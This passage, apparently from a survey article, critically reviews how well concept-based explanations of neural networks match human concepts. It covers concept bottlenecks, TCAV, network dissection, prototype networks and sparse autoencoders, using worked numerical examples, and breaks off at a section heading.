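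*p*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the standardised score of concept *i*. They then compute the entropy, *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and average it over the images. It is 0 if one phrase has the entire share and ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 phrases have equal shares. Lower values are meant to indicate more relevant concepts.

| Concepts | ImageNet100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 |
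| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 |

A set of exp(*H*) equally strong concepts has an entropy of *H*. On ImageNet100, exp(*H*) is about 39 for the relevant list, 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings.

On CUB, the relevant concepts are attributes that people wrote to describe birds, yet they beat Roman law by only 0.19, compared with a margin of 0.84 on ImageNet100. One likely reason is that an attribute such as "grey wing" fits many birds, and each bird has many attributes, so no small group of phrases stands out. The measure favors distinctive concepts, so it can underrate good concepts that aren't distinctive.

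Even the small gap on CUB may be partly due to the different lengths of the lists. The CUB list had 370 concepts and the random list had 2,500. If all the scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the top 100 of 370 would have an entropy of about 4.42, and the top 100 of 2,500 about 4.51. Length alone could then account for over a third of the 0.25 difference between the bird attributes and the random strings.

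The results also depend heavily on the vision-language model. The values in the table come from SAIL. With CLIP, relevant concepts and Roman law practically tied on ImageNet100 (4.479 and 4.480), and Roman law did better on CUB (4.422 against 4.456). With another model, FLAIR, Roman law also did better on ImageNet100. Tapli and colleagues describe the measure as reliable across models, but these figures suggest it can fail to detect even an absurd list of concepts.

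### Are the scores correct?

A relevant list of concepts is of little use if the vision-language model scores them wrongly. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) separated scoring errors from the choice of concepts by giving every model the same human-written concepts. They then compared the labels from three vision-language models with human labels. Each cell shows average precision, then recall.

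| Source of labels | Birds (CUB) | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.13 |

The simple shapes were the hardest, perhaps because the models had seen few such drawings in training. Some of the good results on birds may overstate the models' accuracy. The question to LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, named the class, so LLaVA could have answered from general knowledge of the species without examining the picture. Since all birds of a species share the same labels in CUB, such an answer would usually count as correct. The figures also vary between studies. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues found a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 for Grounding DINO.

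The label-free model predicted well despite its poor concepts. When the task was to say whether a picture contained a red pill shape, its F1 was 0.96, almost equal to the 0.99 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. But its average AUC on the concepts was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck. An AUC so far below the chance level of 0.5 is hard to explain, so the difference between the models is more informative than the exact value.

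Debole and colleagues' version of LaBo used 112 human-written bird concepts and had an F1 of only 0.27 on species. Yang and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 71.8% with up to 50 GPT-3 phrases for each of the 200 species. The two results come from different measures and settings, but Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary retains more information about the species even when its concepts are meaningless, as one would expect from the algebra. The published vocabularies for recognising birds from photographs included "a loud, melodious song", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse".

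Yang and colleagues had also asked people to check LaBo's most heavily weighted concepts. On average over the 11 datasets, people thought a concept described 24.0% of the pictures of its class and only 14.1% of the ten pictures that CLIP scored highest for it. Blurry images in two of the datasets lowered these figures somewhat. The paper nevertheless describes the concepts as largely understandable, visual and factual.

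All these tests used fairly small vision-language models. Debole and colleagues expect that larger ones might label images better but would require more computing power. Better labels would not solve the algebraic problem, however, because a linear classifier can exploit accurate scores in the same way as inaccurate ones.

### Naming features after finding them

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) finds features first and names them afterward, because a network may be unable to detect concepts that someone lists in advance. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a sum of a few learned features. It then names each feature after the word closest to the feature's direction in CLIP's space, from a vocabulary of 20,000. This ensures that the network computes the feature, but the name may not fit, because even the closest word can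 be distant. In a user study, features farther from their names also tended to be less consistent.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to small regions of an image and a larger vocabulary. It also uses relationships between features to choose names, so a feature for sailboats can draw on a broader one for ships. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then judged whether the ten highest-scoring concepts for a photograph were present in it. It judged CFM's names present 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from CFM's own list. The advantage was 20.4 points for the earlier Discover-then-Name model and 26.2 for another sparse autoencoder.

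That is good evidence that CFM describes photographs better than its predecessors, but weaker evidence about individual features, because the judge saw the whole photograph, not just the region where the feature was active. A feature that responds to water but is named "boat" would pass on most pictures of harbours. The test also doesn't measure recall, because it doesn't count boats that the feature missed.

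Accuracy is no better a test of the names given to a sparse autoencoder's features than of names chosen in advance. The autoencoder approximately rebuilds the embedding as *Da*, where *a* holds the feature activations and the columns of *D* are the feature directions. Any linear classifier *W* on the embedding then becomes *WD* on the features, and the calculation doesn't use the names.

Fixing the names first still helps when the user needs particular concepts. Tapli and colleagues give the example of a blood specialist who wants a model to classify cells by specific features of their shape. An autoencoder might never produce those features, whereas a list written in advance at least shows which ones to test.

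## Do concepts and prototypes in image explanations mean what viewers think?

An explanation can illustrate a feature with pictures instead of naming it. A viewer might see five striped objects, or a patch of an earlier photograph with the message "this looks like that". But the viewer has to work out what the pictures have in common, and the network may be responding to something else. Some methods use examples to look for concepts inside an already trained network. Prototype networks make their predictions by comparing each new image with parts of earlier ones.

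### Matching units to marked regions

Freiesleben criticised network dissection for labelling a unit with a concept when their image regions overlap by as little as 4%. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses images labelled with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. These locations form the unit's region. The unit's score for a concept is the area where its region and the concept's overlap, divided by the total area the two cover (intersection over union), with both areas summed over the dataset. The unit is labelled with its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 4%.

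The 0.5% cut-off partly explains the low scores. Suppose a concept covers 5% of the image area. Even if all of the unit's region lay inside the concept, the score would be only 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. If the concept covered only 0.5% of the area, a score of 0.10 would mean that just 18% of the unit's region lay inside it. A viewer would probably accept the label in the first case and reject it in the second, so the score alone is a poor guide to whether the label fits.

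Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image regions that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by a person. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by a person. These figures cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description (194 of 256 in the last layer).

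The best evidence that the matches are not accidental comes from turning the axes of that layer at random, as the bank's two features were turned earlier. The network can make the same predictions from the turned features, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units therefore matched concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did.

### Finding a direction for a concept

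Network dissection can find only the concepts in its collection. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that lets users define their own, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To test "stripes", a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Software trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction *v* at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

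Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for an image *x*, and *h* the function that turns those activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*,

where the gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the score changes with each activation. If *S*(*x*) is positive, a small step along *v* raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this is true:

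TCAV = (number of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra images).

For example, suppose a layer has two units and *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Zebra image | Gradient | *S*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Images A and C count equally, although the zebra score is ten times as sensitive to the direction for A as for C.

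A classifier trained on two sets of random pictures also produces a direction, which can get a high score. If the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient is the same for every image, so any direction scores either 0 or 1, and a meaningless one would score 1 about half the time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of a network they studied, "dotted" got a high score as a concept behind zebras but failed this test.

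Passing the test shows that the direction has a consistent effect, which may still be small. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs would be clearly significant.

TCAV did well in an experiment where the researchers roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with some of the captions wrong, and then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely matched the results. When 50 people looked at saliency maps instead, they correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

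The caption examples were unusually clean, however, because the researchers had scrambled all the other pixels. Examples of most concepts also contain other things. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the example photographs. They suggested that such rankings could reveal biases in the examples. The ranking also shows how a direction named after a job can partly represent clothing.

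### Letting software choose the examples

A user can test only the concepts they think of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, presented ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts by itself. They set three requirements for a concept:

- **Meaningfulness:** each example means something on its own, and different people give it similar meanings.
- **Coherency:** the examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
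- **Importance:** the concept has to be present for the network to predict the class correctly.

ACE takes images of one class and cuts each into segments at three sizes. It passes every segment through a network, groups segments with similar activations, discards the outliers and gives each group a TCAV score.

The results included concepts a user might not have thought to test. For "basketball", the most important group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found jerseys in 48.

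They also tested the concepts' importance more directly than a TCAV score does. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify over 80% of the images it had classified correctly. They then pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly.

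The segments matter to the network, and people in the study could usually spot a segment from a different group. But even when a group meets all three requirements, viewers may not know which property of it the network uses. For example, everyone may agree that some segments show jerseys while the network responds to the large numbers printed on them. ACE also assumes that segments with similar activations look similar to people, and Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends most on this assumption.

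### What examples leave open

Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that this is a general weakness of such methods. They specify or detect a concept through some of its instances, which are not enough to determine what the concept means. He suggests that where people see a plane, a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He compares this to W. V. O. Quine's indeterminacy of reference, the problem that pointing at things never establishes exactly what a word refers to.

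For instance, photographs of zebras on grassland fit "stripes", "zebra" and "savanna" equally well. Using them as the examples of "stripes" can make TCAV give a wrong explanation. Suppose one unit measures stripes perfectly and another measures grass. Each example then has activations of (1, 1), and each random picture has (0, 0). The direction that separates them is (1, 1)/√2, which weights grass and stripes equally. If the zebra score depends only on grass, its gradient is (0, 1), so *S*(*x*) = 1/√2 for every zebra and the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1. Repeating the procedure with other random pictures without grass would give 1 every time, so the concept would pass the significance test although stripes have no effect on the prediction.

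Räz thinks TCAV partly overcomes the indeterminacy of reference, because users can in principle choose as many varied examples as they like. But partly improving the examples may not be enough. Suppose the user replaces half the zebras with striped shirts, and the software takes the difference between the two sets' average activations as the direction. Before rescaling, the direction is (1, 0.5). Its grass component is smaller but still positive, so the TCAV score is still 1. The error disappears only if grass is equally common in both sets.

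Network dissection has another problem, which Räz calls a version of the "bad lot" argument. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the best explanation in a limited set may be false, because the set may not include the true one. Similarly, the best-fitting label for a unit may be wrong if nobody labelled the right concept.

One of Räz's remedies is to combine methods that have different weaknesses, and he cites a slogan from biology that "truth is at the intersection of independent lies". Feature visualisation, for example, generates a picture that activates a unit as strongly as possible, so it doesn't need a set of example photographs, but someone still has to interpret the picture. Räz argues that if TCAV and feature visualisation both point to stripes, researchers can be more confident than they could be with either method alone.

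Checking one method against another helps more when the methods are independent. Running TCAV and network dissection on the same zebra photographs could produce the same mistake twice. Feature visualisation is a better second check, but a person who expects to see stripes may find them in an ambiguous picture.

Räz's other remedy is to test the methods on synthetic images in which researchers have labelled intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the classes. In the example above, they could generate images in which stripes and grass occur independently. As he notes, it is difficult to find a principled way to choose and label the intermediate concepts.

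### Changing the photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) measured how much the choice of examples matters. They applied the same explanation methods to the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

Network dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons compared, depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal image collection. It labeled one neuron a "pool-table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. A simpler method, which fits a weighted sum of concepts to the network's predictions, explained the hockey arena class in terms of grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one collection, and playthings and roads with the other.

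TCAV directions also changed between the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 concepts that a linear classifier could detect well in both collections, and compared the two directions for each concept. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged less than 0.1. In a layer of 500 units, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the two "bag" directions (0.006) and the two "rock" directions (−0.024) were no more alike than random ones. The two "ceiling" directions were more similar, at 0.267, but still far from identical. Many directions can separate the same examples, and the collections also differ in content, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

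Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a network with examples that resemble its training data. This should make the explanation more relevant to the images the network normally handles, but it can also preserve any confusion between features that appear together in those data. If the zebras in the training data always stand on grass, similar examples will not show whether the network is responding to stripes or to grass.

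Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether networks could be using the concepts. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the network recognises those objects first, so they should be easier to recognise than the room. They compared how well objects and rooms were recognised using average precision, adjusted for how common each category is. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilets, 18.8% for showers and 11.1% for bathtubs. The median was 7.6% across all concepts and 37.5% across all scenes. For the CUB birds, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

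This comparison favours the classes, because engineers trained whole networks to recognise them, whereas the concepts had only a linear classifier on top of existing features. A better-trained detector might find bathtubs more easily. But TCAV also relies on linear classifiers, so the result is a reason for caution about the concepts it tests. A network that can barely distinguish bathtubs from other things is unlikely to have recognised a bathroom by its bathtub.

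Even correct concepts help little if viewers cannot keep track of them. In a study with 125 people, some participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts, ticked the concepts they could see, and then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct guesses |
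|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds in many existing methods. The limit comes mainly from people's preferences. When participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Participants' performance suggests a lower limit, since they took much longer with 32 concepts than with 8 and guessed no better.

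### Cutting out the background

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of these problems by building concept directions from precisely outlined parts of images instead of whole photographs. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds the matching regions. The direction for a concept is the average activation of 100 segments that show it minus the average of 100 segments that show other concepts. Since the savanna is outside the segments that show stripes, it should have much less influence on the "stripes" direction.

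People recognised concepts from ConEx more easily than those from ACE. In a study with 58 participants, each person saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five sets of examples. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% with ACE, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Elisha and colleagues also measured how well each direction matched new segments of the same concept. In one standard network, the average cosine similarity was 0.68 for ConEx and 0.53 for ACE. The test did not check whether the direction was less similar to segments without the concept. The segmentation model also chose both the training and test segments, so a mistake it made consistently would not show up in the score.

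Cutting out the background separates "stripes" from "savanna", but not from "zebra". If every striped segment comes from a zebra, the examples still fit both "stripes" and "zebra".

Elisha and colleagues used synthetic images, as Räz recommends, to test which parts of a bird mattered to a network. In the FunnyBirds benchmark, researchers can change individual parts of computer-drawn birds and measure the effect on the prediction. ConEx scored 0.64 for picking out only the parts that mattered, compared with 0.61 for the best of five earlier methods. The researchers supplied the parts in advance, so this tests how well the method measures importance, not whether it finds the right concepts.

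### Classifying by resemblance

Prototype networks avoid one weakness of TCAV and ACE, which require someone to reconstruct afterwards what the network did. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, a network designed to classify images using the same comparisons it shows to viewers. To identify a bird, it might match the bird's head to that of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training photograph.

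The network first turns a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, each of which holds a list of numbers. A prototype *p* is a list of the same length. To find out how strongly the prototype is present, the network compares it with every cell *z* and keeps the highest similarity:

*s* = max over *z* of ln[(*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + *ε*)],

where *d* is the distance between *z* and *p*, and *ε* is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when *d* is zero. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If *ε* is 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

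The network then adds up the weighted scores for each species. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With those weights, the two prototypes would contribute

- 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to "clay-coloured sparrow", and
- 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to "Brewer's sparrow".

ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 for the CUB birds. Training moves cells closer to the prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of its species, so viewers can look at the corresponding patch.

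The explanation is faithful in the sense that these scores determine the prediction. But the formula measures the distance between two lists of numbers and contains nothing about heads or beaks. A single patch leaves even more room for interpretation than a set of examples, because its colour, shape, texture or sharpness might account for the match.

### Where the network's similarity differs from ours

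Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if its similarity scores for image patches match human judgments of similarity. They found that the network can give high scores to patches that look different to people and low scores to patches that look alike.

The researchers added noise to photographs, too faint for people to notice, to make the network match things that look different. In one example, the network had correctly matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in a new photograph. After they added the noise, it matched the prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach, while still identifying the species correctly. They then tried to move any of the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded in 99.5% of photographs with one version of the network and 93.0% with another.

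Training the networks to resist such noise reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. This experiment shows that the similarity scores can be badly wrong, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary use, because the noise came from a deliberate search.

The other experiment is closer to ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half the species at random and compressed their training images as low-quality JPEG files, which people can barely tell from the originals. Networks trained on these images evidently learned to use the compression as a clue. They were 80% to 82% accurate on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% accurate when none of the test images were compressed. If accuracy on the other half of the species stayed at about 80%, accuracy on the affected species must have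 fallen to between 10% and 20%.

The explanations did not show viewers this. For a compressed photograph, they matched parts of the bird to sensible prototypes, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when the researchers supplied the uncompressed version. A viewer who saw two matching heads would assume that the head's shape or colour explained the match. Something similar could happen in medicine if images of sick and healthy patients came from different machines, and doctors would find it harder to notice than a strange match on a bird.

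Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the scores much more stable and largely closed the accuracy gap. This fix works for a clue that engineers already know about. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are often useful, but they present their results as a reason for caution.

Newer designs have not removed the basic problem. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) showed that a recent prototype network can classify bird species with 85% accuracy while using parts of cars as its prototypes. As with the Roman-law words used as concepts for ordinary photographs, the predictions can be accurate even though the explanation is absurd. Baniecki and Biecek chose the car pictures deliberately, so nobody would be fooled by this network. But when a network's prototypes do show birds, viewers may take the visible resemblance as the reason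 for the match.

### What viewers infer from prototypes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can use such explanations. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, covered two methods that highlight regions of an image and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree). The participants had little experience of machine learning, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

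In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the one they thought was correct. The table shows the results for birds. Grad-CAM is one of the highlighting methods, and the last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
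|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since people believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones and did much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But people still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. The first part of the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. People may tend to answer "correct" when they are unsure. The results show more clearly that the explanations often failed to help people notice mistakes.

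The researchers also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the network's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant relationship, but the reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of only about ten data points, too few to detect even a fairly strong one. The evidence that human and network similarity differ in ordinary photographs is therefore good for ProtoTree but inconclusive for ProtoPNet.

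*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the design of these studies. People's ratings of vague qualities, such as similarity, are unreliable on a fine scale. The studies also separated the prototypes by class and hid the network's similarity scores, although many prototype networks compare an image with the prototypes of all classes and use the scores to classify it. Participants therefore saw less information than the network used, and some might have done better with the full explanation.

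The full explanation would have been hard to follow, though. For a single prediction, ProtoPNet produces ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. Kim, Meister and colleagues left out most of this after pilot studies. They also simplified the ProtoTree task because people had found the complete version overwhelming. Participants saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves.

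## Do sparse autoencoder features match human concepts?

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool behind Discover-then-Name's image features, on language models, whose individual neurons are hard to name.

### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

One neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Zhang and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. They cite Nick Cammarata's argument that this neuron detects a single shape that cats and cars share, and people may have no word for that shape.

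The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated properties is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three properties of an image: stripes, wheels and snow. The network could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The first neuron's value would then depend on all three properties and the second neuron's on two of them, so neither neuron would correspond to a single property.

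Later layers can still recover the properties if few of them occur together. For an image with only stripes, the activations are (1, 0). The strength is 1 along the stripes direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so ignoring negative values leaves only stripes. If all three properties are present, their directions cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an image with none of them.

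*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) relies on a mathematical result that the number of usable directions in a layer can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, if the number of features active at once is fixed.

### How an SAE works

An SAE tries to undo superposition. Its encoder turns a model's activations *x* into a longer list of feature activations *a*, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild *x*:

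*a* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Da* + *c*.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *a*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of activation and so keeps most features at zero on any one input. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the *K* highest feature activations.

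This objective doesn't refer to words, labels or people, and it can even favour an awkward set of features over a natural one. Suppose a model represents texts about pets in general by the direction *p* and texts about dogs by *p* + *q*, where *p* and *q* are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with separate "pet" and "dog" features activates both on a dog text, so the penalty, which sums the activations, is 1 + 1 = 2. Another SAE could leave its "pet" feature inactive on dog texts and represent them with a single feature in the direction (*p* + *q*)/√2, which needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations exactly, but the second has the lower penalty.

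Researchers expect SAE features to resemble human concepts because they suspect the model itself represents concepts as directions, with only a few active at a time. If that is wrong, low reconstruction error and high sparsity give no reason to expect readable features.

### Labelling features automatically

SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. The language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score.

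Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that such a description covers what the examples share, which may not be what the feature represents. They propose inserting a feature's direction into a language model's activations and training the model to describe the feature without seeing any examples. Their best version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with existing labels in 52% to 81% of cases for features it had not seen in training, depending on how they chose the features. In a late layer of a model with 1 billion parameters, agreement was only 4% to 11%.

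Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the existing labels are not ground truth, because they came from strongly activating examples. The training descriptions came from such examples too. Agreement therefore shows that a direction contains enough information to predict the usual label, but not that the label is right.

A high interpretability score doesn't guarantee a good SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations chosen for maximum variety. Training on the varied activations gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons, but worse reconstruction.

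### Anthropic's claims

The AI company Anthropic made the best-known claims for SAEs. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt quote many of them in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, their critical replication of Anthropic's work. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers wrote that SAEs produced interpretable features that were "effectively invisible in the neuron basis". In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), they extended the claim to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They reported a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and said that many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in text and images. When they raised the activation of a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

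In 2023, the researchers said that the features were probably not completely monosemantic, because weak activations might have other meanings, and that some were not cleanly interpretable. The largest SAE in the 2024 work had about 34 million features for a single layer, which they thought was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Later that year, another Anthropic team suggested that automatic labels were only hypotheses. It had found that features with labels about discrimination could affect what the model wrote on the subject without predictably making it more or less biased.

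### Looking for the letters of the alphabet

First letters are a good test of correspondence because it is clear which tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, start with a given letter. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 168,964 tokens. For each of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter, they took the smallest feature active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens.

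The feature matched the letter in about 5% of the pairs. In the most common case, 55% of the pairs, the feature was active on almost all the tokens that start with the letter (median recall 0.97), but its total number of active tokens was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter. Those figures imply a precision of about 0.97 ÷ 2.7 = 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of the tokens that activated such a feature would start with something else. Choosing the feature with the best F1 also gave a match in only 5% of pairs, so looking for the smallest broad feature did not cause the low match rate.

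The extra tokens for the *b* feature included "getBean" and "listBox", which are names from computer code. For every letter, the feature was active on 25% to 90% of tokens with that letter in second place but not first, and on only 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place. The SAEs seem to have learned roughly "this letter near the start". But neither the simple descriptions Zhang and colleagues tried nor rules written by a language model fitted the features well. Typical F1 scores were 0.55 to 0.65.

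The usual tests can hide this kind of mismatch. One rule for a *b* feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Scores depend heavily on the share of active tokens in the test. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, and its label fits 90% of those and 2% of the rest. In a sample with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the label has a precision of 0.90 ÷ 0.92 = 0.98 and an F1 of 0.94. In the whole vocabulary, inactive tokens are 99 times as common as active ones, so precision falls to 0.31 and F1 to 0.46.

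Spelling is a narrow test, and SAE features may match meanings better. Zhang and colleagues also looked for pairs in which most tokens that activated one feature also activated a second, broader one. When the broader feature was active on under 1% of tokens, the narrower one matched a more specific kind of the same thing in 70% of the pairs they tested. For example, features for Reuters and CNN were paired with one for news media. But 87% of the narrower features were paired with a very broad feature instead, and only 3% of those pairs showed the same relationship in meaning.

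### When one feature cannot be enough

Some concepts cannot match a single feature, however well the SAE is trained. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active when a weighted sum of the model's activations exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space.

Suppose a model represents the temperature of coffee by one number, and its data contain iced coffee (0 to 10 degrees), lukewarm coffee (30 to 40) and hot coffee (60 to 70). A feature that is active above 50 degrees picks out hot coffee, and one that is active below 20 picks out iced coffee. No single feature can pick out lukewarm coffee, because any threshold that includes it also includes the iced or the hot coffee. Two features can pick it out together if one is active above 20 degrees and the other below 50.

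Zhang and colleagues prove the general version using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. Let *C* be the examples of a concept and *N* all the other data. Leaving aside a technical point about boundaries, one feature can separate *C* from *N* if and only if

hull(*C*) ∩ hull(*N*) = ∅,

and a group of features that must all be active together can do so if and only if

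hull(*C*) ∩ *N* = ∅.

For lukewarm coffee, the first condition fails because hull(*N*) runs from 0 to 70 degrees, which includes the range from 30 to 40. The second condition holds because *N* has no examples in that range. For the concept "iced or hot", both conditions fail because the concept's hull contains the lukewarm coffee.

These theorems describe which features could exist but don't predict which ones training will find. In practice, several features together often match a concept better than any single feature. In one ReLU SAE trained on image embeddings, the best single feature for tench, a kind of fish, had an F1 of 0.446, while five features together reached 0.768. Across 15 concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews, 13 had their best ReLU score with several features. When Top-K SAEs were included, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of the 15. Whether a Top-K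 feature is active also depends on the strength of other features' responses, so the region where it is active can have several boundaries.

### Coffee and coffins

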